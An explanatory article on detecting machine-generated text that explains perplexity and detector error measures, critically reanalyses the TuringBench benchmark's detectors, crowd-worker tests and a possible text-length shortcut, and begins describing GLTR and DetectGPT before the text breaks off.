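# Detecting machine-generated text: TuringBench and the tests that followed

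## What a text detector decides and how its errors are counted

A text detector is a program that classifies a passage as written by a person or by a language model. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) writes the task as a function D(x), which equals 1 if a language model generated the text x and 0 if a human wrote it. This definition doesn't cover text that a person drafted and a model then polished. Researchers call the model that generated a text its generator. A detector flags a text when it classifies it as machine-generated.

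Work on detectors began before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. TuringBench, published in 2021, was the first benchmark (a fixed set of texts and tasks for comparing programs) to test detectors systematically against many generators. ChatGPT then made detection an everyday problem for teachers. *The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (Tang, Chuang and Hu, 2023) describes an instructor at Texas A&M University who had no detector available, so he or she pasted students' final assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them, a question ChatGPT could answer only by generating more text.

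### Questioning an author and judging a page

The name TuringBench alludes to a game that Turing (1950) described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. An interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a hidden man and woman and has to work out which is which. Turing then replaced the man with a machine. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes of questioning.

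The interrogator in Turing's test chooses the questions and can follow up on a weak answer. One of Turing's sample questions asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The reply comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by 100, so the interrogator can use timing and mistakes as evidence. The interrogator also knows that exactly one of the two parties is a machine. A detector has only a finished text, cannot ask follow-up questions, and usually has no second text for comparison.

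Recent versions of the Turing test suggest that the conditions of questioning strongly affect how often people recognise an AI. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) reviews an online game in which over 1.5 million participants had two minutes with a single partner and recognised the AI 62% of the time. It also reviews a study with two partners and no time limit, in which people picked out GPT-4 Turbo in 97% of cases. The two studies used different models, which may explain part of the gap. In Rahimov and colleagues' own experiments, an off-the-shelf model could pass a two-minute single chat but failed when testers had five minutes with a human and an AI side by side. The longer version also paid a bonus for right answers, which may account for some of the difference.

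### How a language model writes

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but the twelve German words in the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy split into 27 tokens.

Given the opening "So long and thanks for", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's simplified four-token example, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write by sampling, the system draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities from the longer text and draws again.

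Operators usually adjust the model's probabilities before the system draws a token. Always taking the most probable token makes the text generic and repetitive, while drawing from the full distribution produces some odd sentences, because the many improbable tokens together hold a sizeable share of the probability. Jurafsky and Martin describe temperature sampling as the most common remedy. It divides the model's raw scores by a number τ before converting them to probabilities. With τ at 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and with τ at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. Top-k sampling is cruder and draws only from the k most probable tokens. Top-k sampling, and temperature sampling with τ below 1, produce text with fewer improbable words than the model's own distribution would give, and a detector can look for that shortage.

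### Perplexity

The usual measure of how predictable a text is to a model is perplexity. For a text W of n tokens,

perplexity(W) = P(w₁w₂…wₙ)^(−1/n)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it. The minus sign turns high probability into low perplexity. The n-th root removes the effect of length, since any long text has a tiny probability.

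Jurafsky and Martin calculate perplexity for the text "red red red red blue" in a language of three words. A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 assigns the text (1/3)⁵, and the perplexity is 3 because three words are equally likely at each step. A second model gives red 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each. It assigns the text 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, and the perplexity falls to 1.89. Under the second model, "blue blue blue blue red" would have a perplexity of about 6.6.

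Perplexity depends on both the text and the model used to measure it. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on the same articles. The perplexity was 962 under a model that ignores context, 170 under one that uses the previous word and 109 under one that uses the previous two. When a detector reports "low perplexity", the result therefore reflects the chosen model as well as the author.

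The case for using the measure in detection is that language models concentrate on patterns common in their training text, while people write in a wider range of styles. Tang and colleagues give this as the reason why machine text tends to score low and human text higher. It is a tendency, and a person who writes plainly, or in a second language, can score low too. (Tang and colleagues define perplexity as the average negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the quantity above. It puts texts in the same order.)

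### Trained classifiers and probability-based detectors

A trained classifier usually starts from an encoder such as BERT or RoBERTa, a neural network that turns each token of a text into a list of numbers, using the words on both sides of it. Encoders learn general facts about language by filling in hidden words, and they do not generate text. To make a detector, researchers add an output that classifies text as human or machine, then continue training on texts whose origin is known. The output is a number between 0 and 1, and the penalty grows as it moves away from the correct label. In an example from the textbook's chapter *Logistic Regression* that also applies here, a classifier gives a text 0.70. The penalty is −log 0.70, or 0.36, if the text is in the target class, and −log 0.30, or 1.2, if it is in the other class. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average penalty. Nobody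 specifies what the network should look for, so it can rely on any difference between the human and machine examples, including an accidental one. *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese texts, links these detectors' performance to the quality and representativeness of their training data.

A probability-based detector does not need that training. It runs the text through an existing language model, called the reference model, and records the probability of each token. It reduces these to one statistic, such as perplexity or the average rank of the tokens among the candidates, and compares that statistic with a cut-off. Much of the literature calls such detectors "zero-shot", which is a slight overstatement because, as *C-ReD* notes, they typically still use labelled texts for calibration. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) points out that results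 depend on the reference model and on the length and structure of the text, and that token probabilities are not always available, especially for proprietary models. When a company keeps its model's probabilities private, the detector has to use a different model as the reference.

### One table of errors

The detector gives each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it flags a text. For example, a hypothetical detector might score 100 human texts and 100 machine texts, with higher scores meaning more machine-like.

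| Threshold | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 | 50 | 98% | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 80 | 89% | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | 40 | 95 | 70% | 0.81 |
| None (flags everything) | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0.67 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the detector flags 10% of human texts, which is its false positive rate, and 80% of machine texts, which is its recall, or true positive rate. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated, here 80 out of 90, or 89%. Unlike the other two rates, which are each calculated within one group of texts, precision depends on the mix of human and machine texts, so it would drop sharply if only a small share of the texts were machine-generated.

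F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it stays close to the lower of the two. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also express it in counts, as twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the false negatives (the machine texts that the detector missed). At 0.50, F1 is 160 / (160 + 10 + 20), or 0.84.

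The bottom row is for a program that simply flags every text. It catches all 100 machine texts and wrongly flags all 100 human texts, so its F1 is 200 / 300, or about 0.67. Flipping a coin for each text would give about 0.5. Lipton and colleagues prove that when a classifier's scores carry no information, labelling everything positive maximises expected F1. An F1 score means little unless the share of machine texts in the set is also known. If that share is b, their formula gives an F1 of 2b / (1 + b) for flagging everything, which is about 0.95 on a set that is 90% machine text.

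The top row of the table shows a more serious problem with F1. At a threshold of 0.75, the detector wrongly flags one human text in a hundred and catches half the machine texts. This would be by far the best setting in the table for a school, but its F1 is 0.662, slightly below the 0.667 for flagging every text. F1 ignores the human texts that the detector correctly leaves alone. Some papers therefore use macro F1, which averages the F1 for the machine class with the F1 for the human class. Flagging every text gives a macro F1 of only 0.33.

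Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, can be misleading when one class is much more common than the other. *Logistic Regression* gives the example of a million tweets, of which 100 are about a pie company. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate but finds none of those 100.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Equivalently, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, with a tie counted as half. The 100 machine texts and 100 human texts in the table form 10,000 pairs. The 50 machine texts in the top band each score higher than 99 human texts and tie with one, so they count for 4,975 pairs. The lower bands add 2,835, 1,125 and 150, for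 a total of 9,085 and an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Ranking a pair of texts, one by a machine and one by a human, is close to the task of Turing's interrogator, who must say which is which. A teacher with a single essay has no pair to compare and needs a threshold. The same detector that ranks 91% of pairs correctly misses half of the machine texts when its threshold is set for a false positive rate of 1%. Some papers now report both measures. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025), for example, gives AUROC (the share of pairs ranked correctly) and the true positive rate at 1% false positives.

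### Seen and unseen generators

All these numbers describe only the texts in the test. In a lenient test, researchers collect texts from a few generators, train the classifier on most of the texts and test it on the rest, so the test texts are new but their generators are not. A stricter test uses texts from an unseen generator, one that contributed nothing to the training data. Real use is more like the stricter test, because companies keep releasing new models and the person who submits a text seldom says which model wrote it.

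*Modeling the Attack* (2025) describes a trade-off between trained classifiers and probability-based detectors. Trained classifiers can be very accurate on familiar generators but can degrade badly on unseen ones. Probability-based detectors are likely to carry over better because they rely on general properties of machine text, such as its greater predictability. This reasoning is based on how the detectors work, and measured results do not always fit it. In the tests of *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective*, a detector based on plain log-likelihood, which has no training set of its own, averaged 92.9 out of 100 on texts from the model ChatGLM and 12.4 on texts from Claude.

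The kind of writing also matters. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026) compared probability-based detectors and trained classifiers on five domains of Chinese text, some of it written by people and models together. For probability-based detectors, the order of difficulty among the domains stayed stable across settings. The trained classifiers' scores were more spread out and their weakest domain kept changing, so it is hard to predict where such a classifier will fail.

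*DeBERTa-ConPara* (October 2026) still listed unseen generators and unfamiliar domains among the conditions that existing detectors handle poorly. For probability-based detectors, it singles out the fixed threshold, which is set on one collection of texts and applied to another with no chance to recalibrate. The invented detector shows how a fixed threshold can fail without any loss of AUROC. If every text in some plainer genre, human or machine, scored 0.25 higher, the ranking and the AUROC of 0.91 would not change, but at the old threshold of 0.50 the detector would flag 40 in 100 human authors instead of 10.

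## TuringBench: nineteen generators against 10,000 news articles

The best-known detectors of 2019 came from teams that had built a text generator and then a program to recognise its output. Their published scores gave little idea of how well these detectors would work on other teams' generators. *TURINGBENCH* (Uchendu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) set up a common test with 19 generators and five detectors. The benchmark consists of a dataset of news articles, two classification tasks and a website for ranking results.

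### Articles, titles and generators

Uchendu and colleagues collected news articles, mostly about politics, from CNN, the *Washington Post* and several collections on Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. The Kaggle articles date from 2014 to 2020, and the others from 2019 and 2020. About 130,000 articles had between 200 and 500 words, and the team used 10,000 of these.

All 19 generators received the title of each article as a prompt, the opening text that a language model continues. One title, "Some investigators struggle to reach Comey", came from a story about congressional investigators who wanted to question the former FBI director James Comey. GPT-2 repeated the title and then wrongly placed the FBI's headquarters in Northern Virginia instead of Washington. GPT-3 began with a Democratic operative comparing somebody to Louis XVI. Each of the 10,000 titles had 20 texts, one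 by journalists and 19 by the generators, for a total of 200,000.

The generators date from roughly 2018 to 2020 and range from 82 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to 175 billion. Seven are OpenAI models: GPT-1, five versions of GPT-2, and GPT-3. Grover, which was designed to write news, comes in three sizes. FAIR_wmt19 and FAIR_wmt20 are English language models that Facebook's AI researchers built for a yearly translation competition. The two PPLM generators are GPT-2 models steered towards a list of political words. Two more are XLNet models, and the last three are CTRL, XLM and Transformer-XL. XLM was designed for work across languages, so it was an odd choice for generating news articles. None of the 19 is a chatbot of the kind that became common after 2022.

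Some of the raw output was very easy to recognise. Certain generators repeated one word many times in a row to reach the requested length, or repeated the last letter of a word dozens of times. A few used the word "CNN" constantly. Uchendu and colleagues removed the repetitions, every word of more than 20 characters, every "CNN" and leftover control symbols. This left 168,612 texts, of which journalists wrote 8,854 and each generator produced between 8,121 and 8,854.

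The deletions were meant to remove artifacts, which are differences between human and machine texts that come from how a dataset was assembled and not from the writing itself. It is debatable whether a repeated last letter counts as one, since anyone who ran the same generator might get the same repetition. The team removed what they had noticed but did not equalise the lengths of the texts, an omission that matters a good deal.

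### Two tasks and a leaderboard

The detection task, which Uchendu and colleagues call the Turing Test task, consists of 19 separate tasks. In each one, a detector has to distinguish the human articles from a nearly equal number of texts written by a single generator. The attribution task combines all the texts, and a program has to identify the writer of each one from 20 possible labels.

For both tasks the team used 70% of the texts for training, 10% for validation during development and 20% for testing. They split the texts by title, so that the journalist's article and all the machine versions of the same story landed in the same set. With a random split, a classifier could have been trained on one version of the Comey story and tested on another, and some of its success might have come from recognising the story.

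For the detection task, Uchendu and colleagues also cut every test article to half its words, while the detectors trained on whole articles. They did this to make the task harder and to imitate the mismatch between training data and real data. They left the test articles whole for attribution, which they considered hard enough already.

The website has a leaderboard for each task and ranks entries by F1. Anyone can download the data, but the organisers asked entrants to send in their code or trained model for private testing. The dataset's public page on Hugging Face, *Turing Bench*, gives October 2022 as the date of the last update, a month before ChatGPT was released.

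### Two detectors from 2019

Two of the five detectors that Uchendu and colleagues tried had done very well in earlier tests. One was Grover, which Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built to study machine-written propaganda in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*. Grover generates the body of an article from a headline, a date, an author and a website. They turned it into a detector by training it further on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones. The largest detector classified 92% of articles correctly when the largest Grover had written half of them, compared with 73% for the best existing alternatives.

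Their explanation for this success begins with how Grover chooses its words. It uses nucleus sampling, drawing each token only from the most probable candidates that together hold a share p of the probability. People writing news aren't bound by this limit. Suppose p is 0.96 and each token of a human article has a 96% chance of falling inside the permitted set. The chance that all 300 tokens of an article do so is 0.96³⁰⁰, or about five in a million, while a machine article stays inside every time. Length matters too, since the chance for a human article of 150 tokens is about two in a thousand. Grover's own probabilities locate the cut-off better than another model's can, which may be why it was the best detector of its own articles.

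A clue of this kind is specific to one generator and one sampling setting, so a detector needs examples of text produced that way. When Zellers and colleagues trained a detector on between 16 and 256 articles from the largest Grover, with no other machine text, its accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised it to about 78%. But they also found that a detector trained only on Grover's articles recognised news from the largest GPT-2 with 96% accuracy.

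The GPT-2 detector came from OpenAI, which had released its GPT-2 models in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) trained a RoBERTa network on GPT-2 output and report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that it was about 95% accurate in tests on 510-token texts from the largest version, GPT-2 XL. Accuracy depended heavily on how GPT-2 sampled its words. One detector trained on top-k text from GPT-2 XL was right 99% of the time on new top-k text, but only 50% of the time, no better than guessing, when GPT-2 XL sampled from its full distribution. Training on text from nucleus sampling removed most of this weakness.

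### Detection results

Uchendu and colleagues ran three existing detectors without retraining them: the medium-sized Grover detector, the GPT-2 detector, and GLTR, a 2019 tool that ranks each word of a text by its probability under GPT-2. GLTR was a visual aid for human readers, so the team added a rule that classified an article as human-written if at least 10% of its words fell outside GPT-2's top 1,000 candidates. The other two detectors were BERT and RoBERTa classifiers, which the team trained separately for each of the 19 generators.

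The table gives the F1 scores, with the generators in order of the average length of their texts. The journalists' articles average 233 words.

| Generator | Average words | Grover detector | GPT-2 detector | GLTR | BERT | RoBERTa | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAIR_wmt20 | 101 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2 XL | 118 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.60 |
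| GPT-2 small | 119 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 large | 120 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 medium | 121 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3 | 130 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| PPLM (DistilGPT-2) | 157 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 PyTorch | 179 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| PPLM (GPT-2) | 189 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
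| Transformer-XL | 212 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| FAIR_wmt19 | 221 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| XLNet base | 226 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Grover mega | 279 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Grover large | 286 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Grover base | 299 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| GPT-1 | 317 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
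| XLM | 388 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| CTRL | 398 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| XLNet large | 416 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| All generators | | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.83 | |

The ready-made detectors average 0.56, 0.60 and 0.57, against 0.88 for BERT and 0.83 for RoBERTa. (The running text of the paper gives 0.85 for both BERT and RoBERTa, but the individual scores average 0.88 and 0.83.)

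It is hard to say how bad a score of 0.56 is because Uchendu and colleagues do not state whether they calculated F1 for the machine class alone or macro F1, the average over both classes. If they used the machine class, a program that flagged every text would have scored between 0.65 and 0.67, beating all three ready-made detectors on average. The scores look more like macro F1. Uchendu and colleagues report that the GPT-2 detector and GLTR called most texts human in the tasks where they scored below 0.4. A program that calls every text human gets zero on the machine class but about 0.34 in macro F1, and none of the 95 scores in the table is lower than that. If the scores are macro F1, the ready-made detectors did only slightly better than random guessing, which scores about 0.5.

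### What retraining changed

The GPT-2 detector and the RoBERTa classifier are both RoBERTa networks. The GPT-2 detector is larger, with 356 million parameters against 125 million, and had already been trained on a great deal of GPT-2 text. The RoBERTa classifier was trained on examples from each generator before being tested on it, and averaged 0.83 against the GPT-2 detector's 0.60. On CTRL, the classifier scored 1.00 and the GPT-2 detector 0.38. Uchendu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the classifier's training on text from each generator.

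The retrained detectors therefore scored higher than the ready-made ones largely because they had been trained on the generators they were tested against. BERT's 0.88 is the average score of 19 BERT classifiers, each tested only on the generator that had supplied its training examples. An editor with a suspicious article would have to know which generator to suspect before choosing a classifier, and none of the 19 would fit a generator outside the benchmark. The scores of about 0.56 to 0.60 are closer to what that editor could have expected from off-the-shelf tools in 2021.

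Ready-made detectors sometimes worked on generators they had not been trained on. The GPT-2 detector scored 0.99 on GPT-1, slightly above the RoBERTa classifier trained for that purpose, and 0.92 on Transformer-XL. Yet it scored only 0.42 on GPT-2 XL, the model whose text it was trained on. Its scores on the main GPT-2 series fell steadily as the generator grew, from 0.56 on the small version to 0.42 on XL. The Grover detector showed the same pattern on Grover's three sizes. From smallest to largest, Zellers and colleagues had measured its accuracy at 98.7%, 91.0% and 79.5%, while in TuringBench it got F1 scores of 0.58, 0.54 and 0.51.

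Test conditions had changed since 2019. Half of an average GPT-2 XL text in TuringBench is about 59 words long, while OpenAI had tested with 510 tokens, or several hundred words. The Grover articles in TuringBench were generated from a title alone, without the date, author and website that Zellers and colleagues had supplied. Uchendu and colleagues do not report the sampling settings of their GPT-2 models, which in OpenAI's experiments could by themselves reduce a detector's accuracy from 99% to 50%. A detector can evidently fail on a generator included in its training data if someone runs that generator differently.

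For the same reason, the gap of roughly 0.3 between the two groups of detectors does not isolate the effect of an unseen generator. Text length, topic and sampling changed along with the generator. A better experiment would train a classifier on one TuringBench generator and test it on another. Uchendu and colleagues did not do this, but *ConDA* (Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues, 2023) later did it with six of the generators. The F1 of a RoBERTa classifier ranged from 4 to 93 out of 100, depending on the pair.

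Detectors have the lowest average scores on FAIR_wmt20 and GPT-3, at 0.49 and 0.55. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that these two generators write the most human-like text, and because both are also the newest in the collection, they see a trend towards text that is harder to detect. But FAIR_wmt20 is the only generator for which retraining did not help. BERT scored 0.47 after training on thousands of its articles, while the Grover detector, which had trained on none, scored 0.58. *GPT-who* (Venkatraman, Uchendu and Lee, 2023), which shares two authors with TuringBench, later reached 1.00 on FAIR_wmt20 with a small set of probability statistics, so the generator's articles must differ detectably from human writing.

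### Naming the generator

Attribution went better than the detection scores might suggest. With 20 labels, guessing would be right about 5% of the time. A RoBERTa classifier was right 82% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.81, and BERT had an F1 of 0.80. An older method, a support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the widest gap between classes) using three-item sequences, scored 0.71. Writeprints, a set of style measurements researchers had used to identify human authors, came last with 0.47.

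One entrant was a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, which Uchendu and colleagues retrained to recognise all 20 writers. It scored 0.77. A GPT-2 detector could hardly tell people from machines without retraining, but it could tell 20 writers apart quite well once it had examples of each. It did have the advantage of working with whole articles here.

It is less clear how much of this is a matter of style. Whole articles keep their original lengths, which vary widely. GPT-1's texts average 317 words, and nearly all fall within a few dozen words of that, while FAIR_wmt20's average 101. One of the programs, BertAA (0.78), includes the number of words among its features. Sentence length can be just as revealing. XLNet large averages 416 words and 4.3 sentences per article, or nearly 100 words per sentence, and XLM is about the same. The journalists average about 16. A program could pick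 out either generator just by counting full stops.

Uchendu and colleagues also plotted all 20 writers using LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological and grammatical categories. The human articles spread across the whole plot, while the machine texts clustered in small areas, which they take as a sign that people have a wider range of styles. They also infer from the overlaps between writers that styles are becoming hard to separate. This second inference is weak, because reducing dozens of measurements to two dimensions can hide differences that a classifier would use, and RoBERTa named the right writer four times out of five.

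### The crowd-worker tests

Uchendu and colleagues also tested people, whom they recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They accepted only workers whose earlier clients had approved at least 95% of their work. They drew 50 articles at random for each generator.

In one test, workers read a single article and voted on whether a machine had written it. Their accuracy was 0.535, which Uchendu and colleagues interpreted as barely better than chance. But every article in that test was machine-generated, although the workers did not know it, so the accuracy is the share of votes for "machine". A worker who always answered "machine" would have scored 100%.

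The 0.54 figure is recall, reported without a false positive rate. Readers who flagged 54% of machine articles would get this score whether they also flagged 54% of human articles, which would show no skill, or only 10%, which would show a good deal. The scores for single generators have the same defect. Workers flagged 74% of the articles by GPT-2 large and 32% of those by Grover base, but this may reflect how suspicious each generator's articles seemed more than any ability to detect machines.

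In the other test, workers got two articles, one by a journalist and one by a generator, and had to say which was the machine's. A habit of answering "machine" can't affect the score here because exactly one article in each pair is machine-written, much as in Turing's original game. Workers chose correctly 51.3% of the time. With 950 pairs and one vote on each, guessing would usually give an accuracy within about three points of 50%, so the result is no evidence that workers could tell the difference overall.

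Accuracy varied by generator. Workers were right about 70% of the time with XLM and 69% with CTRL, but only 28% with FAIR_wmt20, so they usually took the journalist's article for the machine's. Even if each generator drew only 50 votes, luck would seldom move a score more than 14 points from 50%, so the workers apparently noticed something in the FAIR_wmt20 pairs and drew the wrong conclusion from it. It may have been length, since a FAIR_wmt20 article is less than half as long as a journalist's, but Uchendu and colleagues do not say whether the workers saw the full articles.

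Uchendu and colleagues conclude that many models write text that is "to human eyes, indistinguishable" from human text. The paired test supports this only for untrained workers doing a quick online task in 2021. Solaiman and colleagues had already cited a study in which such workers performed at about chance, while university students who first went through some examples did much better.

### Text length as a possible shortcut

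Training on whole articles and testing on halves may have produced some of TuringBench's most quoted results. Uchendu and colleagues do not suggest this hypothesis, which is based on comparing the lengths and scores they published.

A classifier trained on whole articles could learn to tell journalists from FAIR_wmt20 by length alone. The TuringBench team selected human articles of at least 200 words. *Machine-Made Media* (Hanley and Durumeric, 2023), which used the dataset to train its own detector, found that all of the FAIR_wmt20 articles were under 1,000 characters, or about 140 words. A rule that flags everything below 170 words would therefore make almost no mistakes in training. BERT and RoBERTa can learn such a rule because they process each token together with its position.

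Every article in the test set is half its original length, so the average human article is about 116 words long, roughly the length of a machine text in the training set. A detector that relied on the length rule would flag nearly all the human articles. If the published scores are macro F1, BERT's 0.47 on FAIR_wmt20 matches the score of a detector that catches every machine text and wrongly flags about 85% of the human ones.

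The rest of the table fits this fairly well. Six generators (FAIR_wmt20, GPT-3 and four versions of GPT-2) average fewer than 130 words, and they are the only ones on which BERT scores below 0.80. BERT averages 0.70 on these six and 0.96 on the other thirteen, where it never scores below 0.88. Across all 19 generators, the correlation between average length and BERT's F1 is 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation and 0 none.

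In two pairs of related generators, BERT scores higher on the one with longer texts. FAIR_wmt19 and FAIR_wmt20 come from the same laboratory and are of similar size. FAIR_wmt19's texts average 221 words and BERT scores 0.93 on them, while FAIR_wmt20's average 101 words and BERT scores 0.47. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 PyTorch are both GPT-2 models of about 350 million parameters, which the team ran with different software. The medium version's texts average 121 words and BERT scores 0.65 on them, while the PyTorch version's average 179 words and BERT scores 0.99. The software may also have used different sampling settings, so length is not the only possible explanation for the difference between the GPT-2 scores.

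Uchendu and colleagues, however, plotted length against F1 and saw no clear relation for any detector except RoBERTa, whose performance they describe as dependent on length. This is difficult to reconcile with their own figures. The correlation between RoBERTa's F1 and average length is 0.51, lower than BERT's, chiefly because RoBERTa did so badly on XLM's long articles. Plotting all five detectors together may have obscured the pattern, because the Grover detector's scores hardly vary with anything.

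A simpler explanation for the low scores is that short texts contain less evidence. In *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025), every detector got worse as essays shrank from 250 words to 50. Solaiman and colleagues found that their detector passed 90% accuracy only at about 70 English words, and half a GPT-2 XL article is shorter than that. TuringBench's results offer some support too. The GPT-2 detector never trained on TuringBench articles, so it could not have learned their lengths, yet it averages 0.48 on the six generators with short articles and 0.66 on the rest. Another possible explanation is that GPT-3 and the GPT-2 models write better than XLM, which writes poorly.

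The long generators also count against the idea that detectors rely on length alone. XLNet large averages 416 words, so half of one of its articles is about as long as a whole human article. A detector that used only length would classify these halves as human, but BERT scored 1.00, presumably because the hundred-word sentences gave it a better signal. RoBERTa's 0.58 on XLM may mean that it did rely on length, or that the training run went wrong, since the team used default settings throughout.

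Both effects are probably at work, but the published scores cannot separate them. If short texts merely contain too little evidence, a detector should miss machine texts as well as flag human ones. If it learned from the six short generators to treat short texts as machine-written, nearly all its errors should be false positives, in which it mistakes journalists' half-articles for machine text. A false positive rate for each detector would help greatly in distinguishing the two explanations, but Uchendu and colleagues report only F1.

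FAIR_wmt20 and GPT-3 produced short texts, which may have made them harder to detect. Until someone tests this, TuringBench is poor evidence that these two generators wrote the most human-like articles, or that newer generators are harder to detect. The broad gap between ready-made and retrained detectors is a safer finding, because it is widest on several generators that produce long texts, such as CTRL and the largest Grover.

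Halving may have introduced another shortcut, because cutting an article at 50% of its words usually breaks off a sentence. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026) kept sentences whole so that a classifier could not use missing punctuation at the end of a text as a clue. In TuringBench, some generators may have stopped mid-sentence when they reached their word limit, while journalists finish their sentences. After the halving, most of the human test articles would have stopped mid-sentence too.

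Hanley and Durumeric avoided the length problem by matching the lengths of their training texts, with a median of 210 words for machine articles and 224 for human ones. Their BERT detector then caught 98% of the machine articles in TuringBench's validation set and, judging by its precision, wrongly flagged only about 35 of the 975 human ones. Those articles were whole, so the result does not show how well the detector would have done on halves. Two years before TuringBench, Solaiman and colleagues had recommended another remedy, training on texts of random length. Matching has since become easier because *TextMachina* (2024), a program for building detection datasets, truncates texts so that the human and machine classes have similar lengths.

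## Detectors that use a language model's own probabilities

BERT and RoBERTa did well in TuringBench after training on text from every generator in the test. A probability-based detector doesn't need that training, only a reference model to supply the probabilities, so in principle it can work on text from a newly released generator. Researchers developed the best-known detectors of this kind between 2019 and 2024, and each new design addressed a weakness in an earlier one.

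In the formulas, x is a text of n tokens and p(xₜ) is the probability the reference model assigns to the t-th token given the tokens before it. The log-probability of the text, log p(x), is the sum of log p(xₜ) over all n tokens, using natural logarithms. It is never positive and is closer to zero when the text is more predictable.

### GLTR: counting the top guesses

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, looked for the shortage of improbable words that the usual sampling methods leave in machine text. GLTR finds the rank of every token, where rank 1 is the reference model's top guess, and counts the tokens within the top k:

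share(k) = (number of tokens with rank ≤ k) / n

GLTR colours a token green if it ranks in the top 10 of the reference model's predictions, yellow in the top 100, red in the top 1,000 and purple otherwise. The calculation takes a single run of the reference model, and the public version offered the smallest GPT-2 for this. In a sample from the largest GPT-2, no token was purple and very few were red. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract had many more red and purple tokens.

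Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 articles from each of six sources: the largest GPT-2 at two sampling settings, the *Washington Post*'s automatic reporting system Heliograf, children's books, the *New York Times* and scientific abstracts. A simple classifier based on the four colours reached an AUROC of 0.87 on sources it had not trained on, compared with 0.71 for the average probability of the words. Thirty-five students also judged short texts, and their accuracy rose from 54% to 72% when the colours were visible. All the students saw the uncoloured texts first and had a brief tutorial before the coloured ones, so practice may explain some of the gain.

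GLTR's weakness is that it uses the same cut-offs for every text. A report on a familiar subject contains many top-10 words whether a person or a machine wrote it, and GLTR does not adjust for how many are typical of that subject.

### DetectGPT: comparing reworded copies

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, compared each text with slightly different versions of itself. Suppose a model wrote a sentence by choosing words it found probable. Almost any small change will then make the sentence less probable to that model. A person's sentence did not come from the model's preferences, so a small change may move its probability either way. The score is

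d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

where x̃ is a reworded copy of x. To make the copies, DetectGPT hides two-word stretches until about 15% of the words are gone, then has another language model, T5, fill the gaps. It also divides d(x) by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities, which typically adds about 0.02 to the AUROC.

Mitchell and colleagues describe d(x) as a measure of curvature. If rewording a text is like taking a small random step z from it, with opposite steps equally likely, then

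log p(x) − average of log p(x + z) ≈ −½ tr(H)

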